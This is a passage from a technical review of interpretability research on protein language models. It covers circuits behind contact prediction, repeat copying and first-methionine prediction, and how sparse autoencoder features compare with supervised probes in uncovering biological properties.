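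Nainani, Reimer and colleagues, in *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, used two proteins in which ESM-2 650M shows this jump. One is MetXA, a bacterial enzyme, and the other is TOP2, a yeast enzyme that acts on DNA. They measured the predicted contact probability between two segments $R_1$ and $R_2$ relative to its value for the complete sequence:

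$$m(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in R_1}\sum_{j \in R_2} p(i, j \text{ in contact} \mid x)}{\sum_{i \in R_1}\sum_{j \in R_2} p(i, j \text{ in contact} \mid x_{\text{full}})}$$

Unmasking two more residues raised this score from 0.02 to 0.58 in MetXA, and unmasking four raised it from 0.06 to 0.86 in TOP2.

Nainani and colleagues described the hidden states of eight layers with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each hidden state as a few active features from a large dictionary, here up to 64 of 4,096 for each residue. Each feature at each position is a possible cause of the jump, giving about 13 million candidates for MetXA. They used gradients to estimate how much the score would fall if one candidate took its value from the failed run. They then kept only the highest-ranked candidates and set all the others to their values from the failed run.

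For MetXA, 2,401 candidates (0.022%) were enough to retain 70% of the successful score, as were 1,801 (0.015%) for TOP2. To make manual inspection possible, the researchers also searched for the smallest sufficient set within single layers and removed the features they could label. The last column gives the resulting loss as a share of what the layer's features had to contribute to reach the 70% threshold.

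| Protein | Layer | Labeled features | Labeled candidates in the smallest set | Loss when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA | 4 | short motifs | 10 of 30 | 35% |
| MetXA | 8 | domains | 5 of 11 | 47% |
| MetXA | 12 | domains | 8 of 50 | 38% |
| TOP2 | 4 | short motifs | 13 of 29 | 19% |
| TOP2 | 12 | domains | 5 of 18 | 31% |
| TOP2 | 16 | domains | 6 of 25 | 16% |

The motif features are very simple. One of them activates two positions before an isoleucine. In MetXA, it switched on at residue 131 only when the isoleucine at residue 133 was visible. The domain features respond to whole types of domain, and at least 17 of the 23 tested had an AUC above 0.95 for distinguishing proteins with the domain from those without it.

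Nainani and colleagues used path patching to test whether the motif features activate the domain features. They set one motif feature to its value from the failed input and recorded the new value of a domain feature in a later layer. In a fresh run on the successful input, they changed only that domain feature to the recorded value and measured the contact score again. Any drop in the score must have come through the link between those two features. In MetXA, several of the stronger links ran from motif features in layer 4 to a layer 12 feature for MetXA's own fold, the alpha/beta-hydrolase fold.

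This helps answer a question that Zhang and colleagues couldn't settle, whether ESM-2 retrieves contacts by recognizing motifs or families. In these two proteins it appears to do both, first recognizing motifs and then using them as evidence for a domain. A high probe score for domains at layer 12 could not have shown this, because the score could also be high if the domain information had no effect on the predicted contacts.

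The effects of removing features are better established than the features' labels. In layer 8, removing features labeled for domains that MetXA doesn't have caused a 38% loss, while removing the feature for its own domain caused a 9.5% loss. Nainani and colleagues suggest that ESM-2 cross-checks related folds. A feature labeled "transketolase" might also respond to something that several kinds of domain share, which would make the label too narrow. Most of the important features in these layers have no label. The two proteins were selected because they show the jump, so ESM-2 may process other proteins differently.

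### Copying from a repeat

Many proteins contain two copies of the same segment, often with a few mutations between them. A language model can fill in a masked residue in one copy by reproducing the matching residue from the other. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied this in ESM C 600M and in ESM-3, a related model trained on structures and functional annotations as well as sequences. Both models predicted more than 99% of masked residues correctly when the two copies were identical and about 79% when they differed.

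For the intervention, Pomerants and colleagues replaced every amino acid in the unmasked copy with its most likely evolutionary substitute. They recorded what each attention head and feed-forward part computed on this altered sequence. They then ran the original sequence with some components intact and the rest set to their values from the altered run. If $\bar L$ is the average log probability of the correct amino acid, the share of performance that a set of components $c$ preserves is

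$$F(c) = \frac{\bar L_c - \bar L_{\text{altered}}}{\bar L_{\text{original}} - \bar L_{\text{altered}}}$$

In ESM-3, preserving 85% took about 14% of the components for identical repeats and about 17% for repeats with mutations. The components found for mutated repeats also worked on identical ones, but those found for identical repeats didn't fully work on mutated ones. So ESM-3 appears to have one core mechanism for repeats, with additions that handle mutations.

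Of the 149 attention heads that consistently belonged to the larger set, 99 attended to residues at fixed distances and 43 favored particular amino acids. The remaining seven were induction heads, which researchers already knew from text models. They attend from the masked residue to the matching residue in the other copy. They were the first heads to raise the probability of the correct amino acid, which they did in the middle layers. Feed-forward parts refined the prediction later.

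Some of the important units in ESM-3's feed-forward parts responded to groups of amino acids with similar structural effects, such as glycine and proline, which tend to disrupt helices. Pomerants and colleagues found no units for these helix breakers in ESM C and suggest that ESM-3's training on structures may explain the difference. But these groups depend only on which amino acid is present. A unit that responds to every proline doesn't represent whether that proline is in a helix, so the comparison doesn't show whether either model uses a residue's actual secondary structure.

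### What small circuits leave out

The share of components in a circuit depends heavily on what the researchers left running outside it. Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, present a third kind of circuit, which they found with a method called ProtoMech. They trained a replacement for the feed-forward parts of ESM-2 8M. In each layer $l'$, it computes a vector of sparse features $a^{(l')}$, and it predicts the feed-forward output of layer $l$ from the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

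$$\hat y^{(l)} = \sum_{l'=1}^{l} W^{l' \to l} a^{(l')} + b^{(l)}$$

They measured the result by fitting probes to the last feed-forward output. A logistic regression identified protein families with an average F1 of 0.92 from ESM-2's own output, 0.82 from the replacement and 0.73 from an average of only 150 features. A small convolutional network predicted the measured effects of mutations with an average rank correlation of 0.50 from the original output, 0.41 from the replacement and 0.38 from a circuit of about 167 features.

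| Study | Output | Part kept | Performance preserved | What else stayed intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nainani and colleagues | predicted contact in MetXA | 0.022% of features at single positions | 70% | what the autoencoders failed to describe |
| Pomerants and colleagues | masked residue in a mutated repeat | about 17% of components | 85% | no other heads or feed-forward parts |
| Tsui and colleagues | probe for protein family | 0.8% of features | 79% | all attention outputs |

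The circuits in the first and third rows look much smaller than those in the second, but their scores depended more on information outside the circuit. A sparse autoencoder never reproduces a hidden state exactly, and Nainani and colleagues left the remaining error in place so that the model would still work. At layer 8 of TOP2, this error alone kept the contact score at 0.59, just below the threshold of about 0.60, so there was almost nothing left for the features at that layer to explain.

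Tsui and colleagues held all attention outputs at their values from the original run, because replacing them as well caused errors to build up. Their circuits therefore show which features help a probe recognize a family after the original model's attention has moved information between residues. The circuits explain the probe's output rather than ESM-2's.

The ProtoMech steering experiment does change ESM-2's own predictions. The researchers fixed features in a circuit at high values, converted the result into amino acid probabilities, and chose up to five mutations. Their best design had the highest predicted score in five of seven datasets of measured mutations, counting one tie. They compared it with designs from random mutations, a single steering direction, and a simpler replacement that treats each layer separately. On GB1, the average score was 1.67 for ProtoMech, 1.97 for the simpler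 replacement, and −2.76 for random mutations.

These scores come from another convolutional network, not from laboratory measurements. That network has the same architecture as the probe that selected the circuits and was trained on the same kind of data, so it could make the same mistakes. The large gap between these scores and those for random mutations is good evidence that the features influence ESM-2's output in a useful direction, but the small differences between the two replacements are much weaker evidence.

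### The first methionine

A correct prediction can also come from a default that has little to do with the protein. Cells start nearly every protein with methionine, although they often remove it later. In *Retrieval and competition*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) masked the first residue of 500 proteins that begin with some other amino acid. ESM-2 8M still predicted methionine for most of them. It also did so for shuffled proteins and random strings of amino acids.

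They traced this prediction by setting components to zero at the masked position. Removing the attention part of layer 6, the last layer, stopped the model from predicting methionine in 91% of sequences. Removing only head 8 in that layer did so in about 65%. This head attends almost exclusively to the marker at the start of the sequence, whose vector most probing studies discard.

The marker is present in every run, so something else must restrict the prediction to the first position. Jedryszek and Crook patched hidden states between runs with the mask at the start and inside the protein. Patching the marker's state had little effect, but patching the masked residue's state at layer 6 fully restored the methionine prediction. The masked residue's state therefore determines whether head 8 retrieves methionine from the marker.

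Earlier layers build that state. Jedryszek and Crook found that with only head 8 of layer 6 active among the attention heads they tested, the model predicted methionine in 5% of sequences. With only head 8 of layer 1 active, it did so in 50%, and with both active, in 100%. When they added the two heads' outputs together without letting the layer 1 head affect the layer 6 head, the model predicted methionine in 15% of sequences, so testing each head separately would have missed most of the effect.

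The rest of the sequence can override the model's default prediction of methionine. When a chain of alanines followed the masked residue, the score for methionine stayed roughly constant, while the score for alanine rose with the length of the chain and overtook it after nine or ten residues. The same competition keeps the model from predicting methionine in the interior of a protein sequence. The full model never predicted it at the internal positions tested, but the methionine circuit alone predicted it at 41% of them.

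## Do sparse autoencoders find more than supervised probes?

When biologists have labeled a property, a supervised probe usually predicts it better than any single feature of a sparse autoencoder. But a sparse autoencoder needs no labels to train, so it can suggest properties that nobody has labeled. Researchers have used such features to find gaps in protein databases, but there is little evidence so far that the features have revealed new biology.

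### Several properties in one number

A supervised probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. An alternative is to examine each number in a hidden state separately and see which residues make it large. Researchers call these numbers neurons, and few have a clear meaning because most respond to several unrelated properties. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more properties than it has neurons by giving each property a direction instead of its own neuron.

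Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers but has to represent three properties, with directions 120 degrees apart:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

Neither number corresponds to a single property. The first is 1 for property 1 and −½ for both of the others. We can still identify the properties if we take the dot product of the hidden state with each direction and set negative results to zero. A residue with only property 1 then gives (1, 0, 0), and a residue with properties 1 and 2 gives (½, ½, 0). With all three properties, the hidden state is (0, 0) and nothing can be recovered. Superposition therefore works only if few properties are present at once, and sparse autoencoders rely on this assumption.

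### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder turns a hidden state $h$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and the decoder rebuilds the hidden state from them:

$$f = \max\left(0,\ W_{\text{enc}}\, h + b_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the hidden state when it is active. Training minimizes

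$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalizes errors in the rebuilt hidden state, and the second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to represent each hidden state with only a few features.

Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, used a variant called TopK. It keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero:

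$$f = \text{TopK}\left(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}})\right), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\, f + b_{\text{pre}}$$

In a TopK autoencoder, the researcher sets the number of active features directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. Adams and colleagues trained theirs on a million sequences. To compare layers of ESM-2 650M, they used $k = 64$ and 4,096 features, so at most 1.6% of the features are active at any residue. They note that TopK may worsen absorption, in which a specific feature takes over some cases from a general one. For example, a general helix feature might be inactive in one enzyme family because a more specific feature already represents that family's helices.

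For *InterPLM*, Elana Simon and James Zou applied autoencoders with a sparsity penalty to all six layers of ESM-2 8M, expanding each hidden state from 320 numbers to 10,240 features. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched known annotations. Labels therefore influenced which features the study reported, although the training did not use them.

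### Matching features to annotations

Researchers interpret a feature by comparing the residues where it is active with annotations in a database. *InterPLM* used 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, including binding sites, motifs and domains, in 50,000 proteins. Ordinary F1 is too strict for this purpose because a feature can identify a domain while activating at only a few of its residues. For example, one feature activates at two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinase domains, which are hundreds of residues long. It found all 45 of these domains in the test set with no false detections, but its recall per residue was 0.011, which gives an F1 of 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore calculated recall per domain and precision per residue, which gives the same feature an F1 of 1.

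A feature counted as matched if its F1 with some concept was above 0.5 on both halves of the data. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched, covering up to 143 concepts. At most 46 individual neurons matched, covering at most 15 concepts.

The difference in the first comparison is smaller than it looks because a layer has 32 times as many features as neurons. In the best layer, about 25% of features matched, compared with 14% of neurons. The number of concepts matched is better evidence, although each concept also had 32 times as many features as neurons to match. A control with shuffled model weights had the same number of features, and none matched a biological concept, though hundreds matched individual amino acids. A large number of features is therefore not enough to produce the matches with biological concepts.

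The exact counts are uncertain. The *InterPLM* preprint also states that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20% of features across layers, and the review *From conservation scores to language models* gives 2,309 features instead of 2,548. But by any of these counts, most features have no match in Swiss-Prot.

Researchers often ask a text model to describe such features. Simon and Zou gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet examples of proteins that activated a feature to different degrees, then had it use its own description to predict how strongly other proteins would activate the feature. Over 1,200 features, the median correlation with the true values was 0.72. This does test the descriptions, but only against the highest activation in each protein, so a description that only named the right protein family could do well.

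*Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations* (Gujral, Bafna and colleagues, 2025) used Claude to compare the features with what was known about whole proteins. MIT News' *Researchers glimpse the inner workings of protein language models* reports that the features most often corresponded to protein families and to functions such as metabolic and biosynthetic processes. As an example, the article describes expanding a protein's representation from 480 numbers to about 20,000. It also calls the study the first to use sparse autoencoders on protein language models, but the *InterPLM* preprint appeared nine months earlier.

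Automatic description now extends to the largest models. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) presents an autoencoder for layer 60 of the 80-layer ESM C 6B. GPT-5 described all 16,384 of its features and assigned 3,096 to structural motifs, 2,984 to binding sites for small molecules and 1,431 to disorder. Checking whether the descriptions are accurate requires a test like the one in *InterPLM*, because these counts only show how GPT-5 sorted the features.

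### Features at different depths

Adams and colleagues called a feature family-specific if it could identify the members of one protein family with an F1 above 0.7. One such feature responds strongly to the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down antibiotics, and only weakly to similar helices in other proteins. They write in the introduction that family-specific features are most common in the middle layers, but their detailed results show a somewhat earlier peak, in the early-to-middle layers, followed by a decline. These results agree with the circuit study of contact prediction, which found domain features at layers 8 to 16 of the same 33-layer model.

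The number of family-specific features also depends on the autoencoder's settings. Adams and colleagues found more of them when they allowed fewer active features per residue or made the dictionary larger. Counts from different studies are therefore not comparable, though layers can be compared if the settings stay the same.

Features that cover long stretches of a protein were more common in earlier layers, and features active over short stretches were more common in later ones. This fits the explanation based on the training task better than the idea that a model builds ever larger units with depth, which would lead to the opposite pattern.

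Features can also explain why a probe does badly at some layers. Adams and colleagues fitted probes to the features and inspected the features with the largest weights. At layer 4, the top feature for predicting helices responded to proline, which often occurs at the ends of helices. At layer 16, the top five responded almost exclusively to helices. Across the model, Adams and colleagues found separate features for the start of a helix, buried helices and helices of a certain length. For melting temperature, the top features at layer 24 each responded to a single amino acid. This supports Joeres and colleagues' suggestion that a melting temperature probe may rely largely on amino acid composition.

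### Local geometry and context on one side

Databases describe only part of what a feature might respond to, so Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026), in *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, checked whether features match the shape of the chain. For each residue, they calculated 44 numbers, such as curvature, torsion and contact counts, from the 21-residue window around it in a predicted structure. They then trained a classifier for each feature of ESM-2 8M to predict the residues where the feature is active. A feature counts as annotated if the prediction is significantly better than with shuffled activations. The table gives the share of features annotated by each type of information.

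| Type of information | Layer 2 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local geometry | 84% | 93% | 94% |
| Short sequence motif | 69% | 78% | 77% |
| Position in the chain | 62% | 79% | 71% |
| Database label for the residue | 42% | 61% | 68% |

These percentages are much higher than those in *InterPLM*, mainly because the standard is lower. A feature is typically active at about 1% of residues, so random predictions have an AUPRC of about 0.01. A score of 0.05 could be significant even if geometry predicts the feature poorly, and Setlur and colleagues warn that significance here does not measure predictive strength. The 44 numbers also include amino acid composition, so some of the "geometric" features may respond to chemistry. More usefully, geometry could distinguish features with the same database label, which suggests that the labels are too coarse for many features.

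Features also differ between models that read the whole chain and models that read from left to right. *Structural Locality Differentiates Residue-Tokenised Bidirectional and Causal Protein Language Model Families* compares TopK features at nine relative depths. At every depth, features in ESM-2 had stronger structural locality than those in the left-to-right model RITA, meaning that their activity was more concentrated on residues that are close in the folded protein. One-sided context is a plausible cause, but the two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

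### Probes and features on equal terms

Jedryszek and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with supervised probes in Boltz-1, using the same proteins and labels for both. They trained autoencoders with 2,048 features, of which 256 could be active at once, and chose the best single feature for each property.

| Predictor at the end of the trunk | Helix, F1 | Strand, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised probe | 0.85 | 0.82 |
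| Best single feature | 0.73 | 0.51 |

A probe fitted to all of the features together recovered about 97% of the original probe's F1 in the trunk, but only about 82% in the diffusion module. Information about strands was therefore present in the features but spread over many of them. Splitting a property in this way lowers the F1 of any single feature. If a feature responded only to buried helices, and these made up half of all helical residues, its recall for helices would be 0.5 and its F1 could not exceed 0.67, even with no false positives.

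Adams and colleagues found that in ESM-2 650M, probes on sparse autoencoder features performed about as well as probes on hidden states for four tasks, and better for secondary structure in most layers. The autoencoder can't have added information, but its encoder is nonlinear, so a linear probe on the features can draw distinctions that a linear probe on the hidden state cannot. The probe on the features also has about three times as many inputs.

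Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, made a broader comparison across 110 Swiss-Prot concepts, but tested only single units, without a full probe on the hidden states. They trained a diffusion model to generate realistic ESM-2 hidden states, and call the units inside it meta-neurons. For each concept, they selected the best unit of each kind on half of the proteins and measured its AUC on the other half. The residues without the concept came from the same proteins as those with it, so a unit couldn't score well just by responding to the protein as a whole.

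| Best single unit | ESM-2 8M, mean AUC | ESM-2 650M, mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-neuron | 0.903 | 0.932 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature (*InterPLM*) | 0.845 | 0.872 |
| ESM-2's own feed-forward neuron | 0.877 | 0.850 |
| One number of the hidden state | 0.833 | 0.872 |

In the smaller model, ESM-2's own feed-forward neurons did better than the autoencoder's features. In the larger one, the best single dimension of the hidden state did equally well. These results seem to contradict the large advantage over neurons in *InterPLM*, but much of the difference could come from the scores used. The score in *InterPLM* favors narrow features, while AUC favors neurons that respond to several things. The tyrosine recombinase feature scores 1 in *InterPLM* but would have an AUC of only about 0.505 per residue, because it is inactive at nearly 99% of the residues in the domain. A neuron that finds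 half the residues of a concept and wrongly flags 9% of the others could have an AUC above 0.8, but if the concept covers 1% of residues, only about 5% of the neuron's detections are correct.

Hinjos and Urcelay conclude that meta-neurons mostly concentrate information that the autoencoder spreads over several features, so their lead doesn't come from new information either. They fitted probes to as many as 20 autoencoder features at once. In the smaller model, the meta-neuron had beaten the best single feature on 104 concepts, and the new probes matched it on 94 of them. In the larger model, they matched it on 101 of 105.

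Labels can also help train the autoencoder. *ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary sparse autoencoder features still mix several concepts, and uses annotations to guide the autoencoder toward separate ones. This may give cleaner features for known properties, but it loses some of the independence from labels that makes sparse autoencoders attractive.

### The best of thousands

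Choosing the best of thousands of features can make chance look like a discovery, above all for rare concepts. Suppose that 3 of 99 proteins have some property, and that each feature is active in three proteins chosen at random. A feature matches at least two of the three with probability

$$\frac{\binom{3}{2}\binom{96}{1} + 1}{\binom{99}{3}} = \frac{289}{156{,}849} \approx 0.0018$$

We would expect almost four such matches among 2,048 independent features, and the chance of at least one is about 98%. The best feature would then have an F1 of at least 0.67 without representing anything, and its score would fall to about 0.03 on new proteins.

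Testing the chosen feature on other proteins, as both *InterPLM* and Hinjos and Urcelay did, removes this kind of error. It helps less if the proteins used to choose the feature are related to those used to test it. *InterPLM* reports no step to keep related proteins in the same half when it divided its 50,000 proteins, so a feature that recognizes only one family could score well in both halves. Setlur and colleagues reduced this risk by sampling at most one protein from each cluster of similar sequences.

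The dictionary an autoencoder learns also depends on the random starting point of its training, according to evidence cited by Hinjos and Urcelay. A feature that appears in several training runs is a better candidate for a real property of the model than one found in a single run.

Like a good probe score, a matched feature shows only a correlation. Hinjos and Urcelay tried to generate proteins with a zinc finger, a small domain held together by a zinc ion, by fixing the best-matching feature at a high value. The feature detected zinc fingers with an F1 of 0.907, but none of the resulting sequences contained one. The same method did produce helices. In Boltz-1, adding the coil probe's direction increased coil, but adding the best coil feature's direction did not.

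Other features do affect the output in ways that match their labels. Collagen has a glycine at every third position, and *InterPLM* describes three features that activate on this pattern. Simon and Zou strengthened them at a single glycine, which raised the probability of glycine at a masked residue three positions later. Strengthening features that activate on glycine regardless of the pattern affected only the edited position. This is good evidence that ESM-2 8M can use the periodic features, although the test used one short artificial sequence.

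### New biology or a description of the model?

The reply to these criticisms is that sparse autoencoders are meant to find unknown properties, so a comparison on labeled ones misses their purpose. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) recommends them for this use. Protein biology still has much to discover. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, the main database of short functional motifs in eukaryotes had only about 350 entries in 2025.

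The best-supported finds so far are annotations that are missing from one database but present in another. One *InterPLM* feature activates on a conserved position in the Nudix box, a motif found in a group of enzymes. It was highly active in one protein for which InterPro listed the motif but Swiss-Prot did not. Another feature led to binding sites for a sugar compound and magnesium that Swiss-Prot doesn't record for certain enzymes. Simon and Zou say these would need further validation.

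Claims about unknown mechanisms are weaker. Adams and colleagues' probe picked out features for nuclear localization signals, the short sequences that direct a protein to the cell nucleus. They argue that this would have been a strong hypothesis if biologists hadn't already known about the signals. Rediscovering known signals is a reasonable test of the method, but it doesn't show how many unfamiliar features would prove equally meaningful. For example, another of their features helps predict which proteins are in membranes and responds mainly to runs of alanine. It could reflect an unknown mechanism, a bias in the data or a fault in the autoencoder. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* likewise reports residues that might stabilize nanobodies (small antibody fragments), alongside residues already known to do so.

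Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, object that interpretability research explains the model and not the world. They accept that features of ESM-2 correspond to known biological concepts, but cite models that predict well without having learned the underlying mechanism, such as networks in one study that predicted the paths of planets accurately without learning Newton's laws. Analyzing a model's hidden states can't recover a mechanism the model hasn't learned.

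Features might also reflect the structure of the input rather than the model's computation. The LessWrong post *weird features in protein llms the gram lens* illustrates this with a toy model that gives every segment of six amino acids a random vector. An autoencoder trained on those vectors could learn a feature for each common segment, although the toy model would have learned nothing about proteins. The shuffled-weight control in *InterPLM* partly addresses this objection. Features for binding sites and domains disappeared when the model's weights were shuffled. Features for amino acids remained, so they are not evidence of learning.

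The objection about the world is strongest against claims that a feature explains why a protein works. A claim that certain residues form an unrecognized motif is easier to defend, because biologists can check it without trusting the model, either by looking for the same pattern in related proteins or by mutating the residues and measuring the effect. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* uses existing mutation measurements and reports that proteins lost more function when a mutation silenced a labeled feature at more positions. However, a feature could pass this test by tracking evolutionary conservation, so researchers should also compare it with a simple conservation score.

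Features can also be less general than they first seem. In the DNA model Evo 2, researchers had found a feature associated with prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. *LAMBDA* tests it as a detector on other genomes. The feature marked prophages cleanly in some genomes but gave noisy or misplaced signals in others. It does track prophages, but a supervised classifier on the same model again detected them better, with an average MCC of 0.680 compared with 0.636 for the feature.
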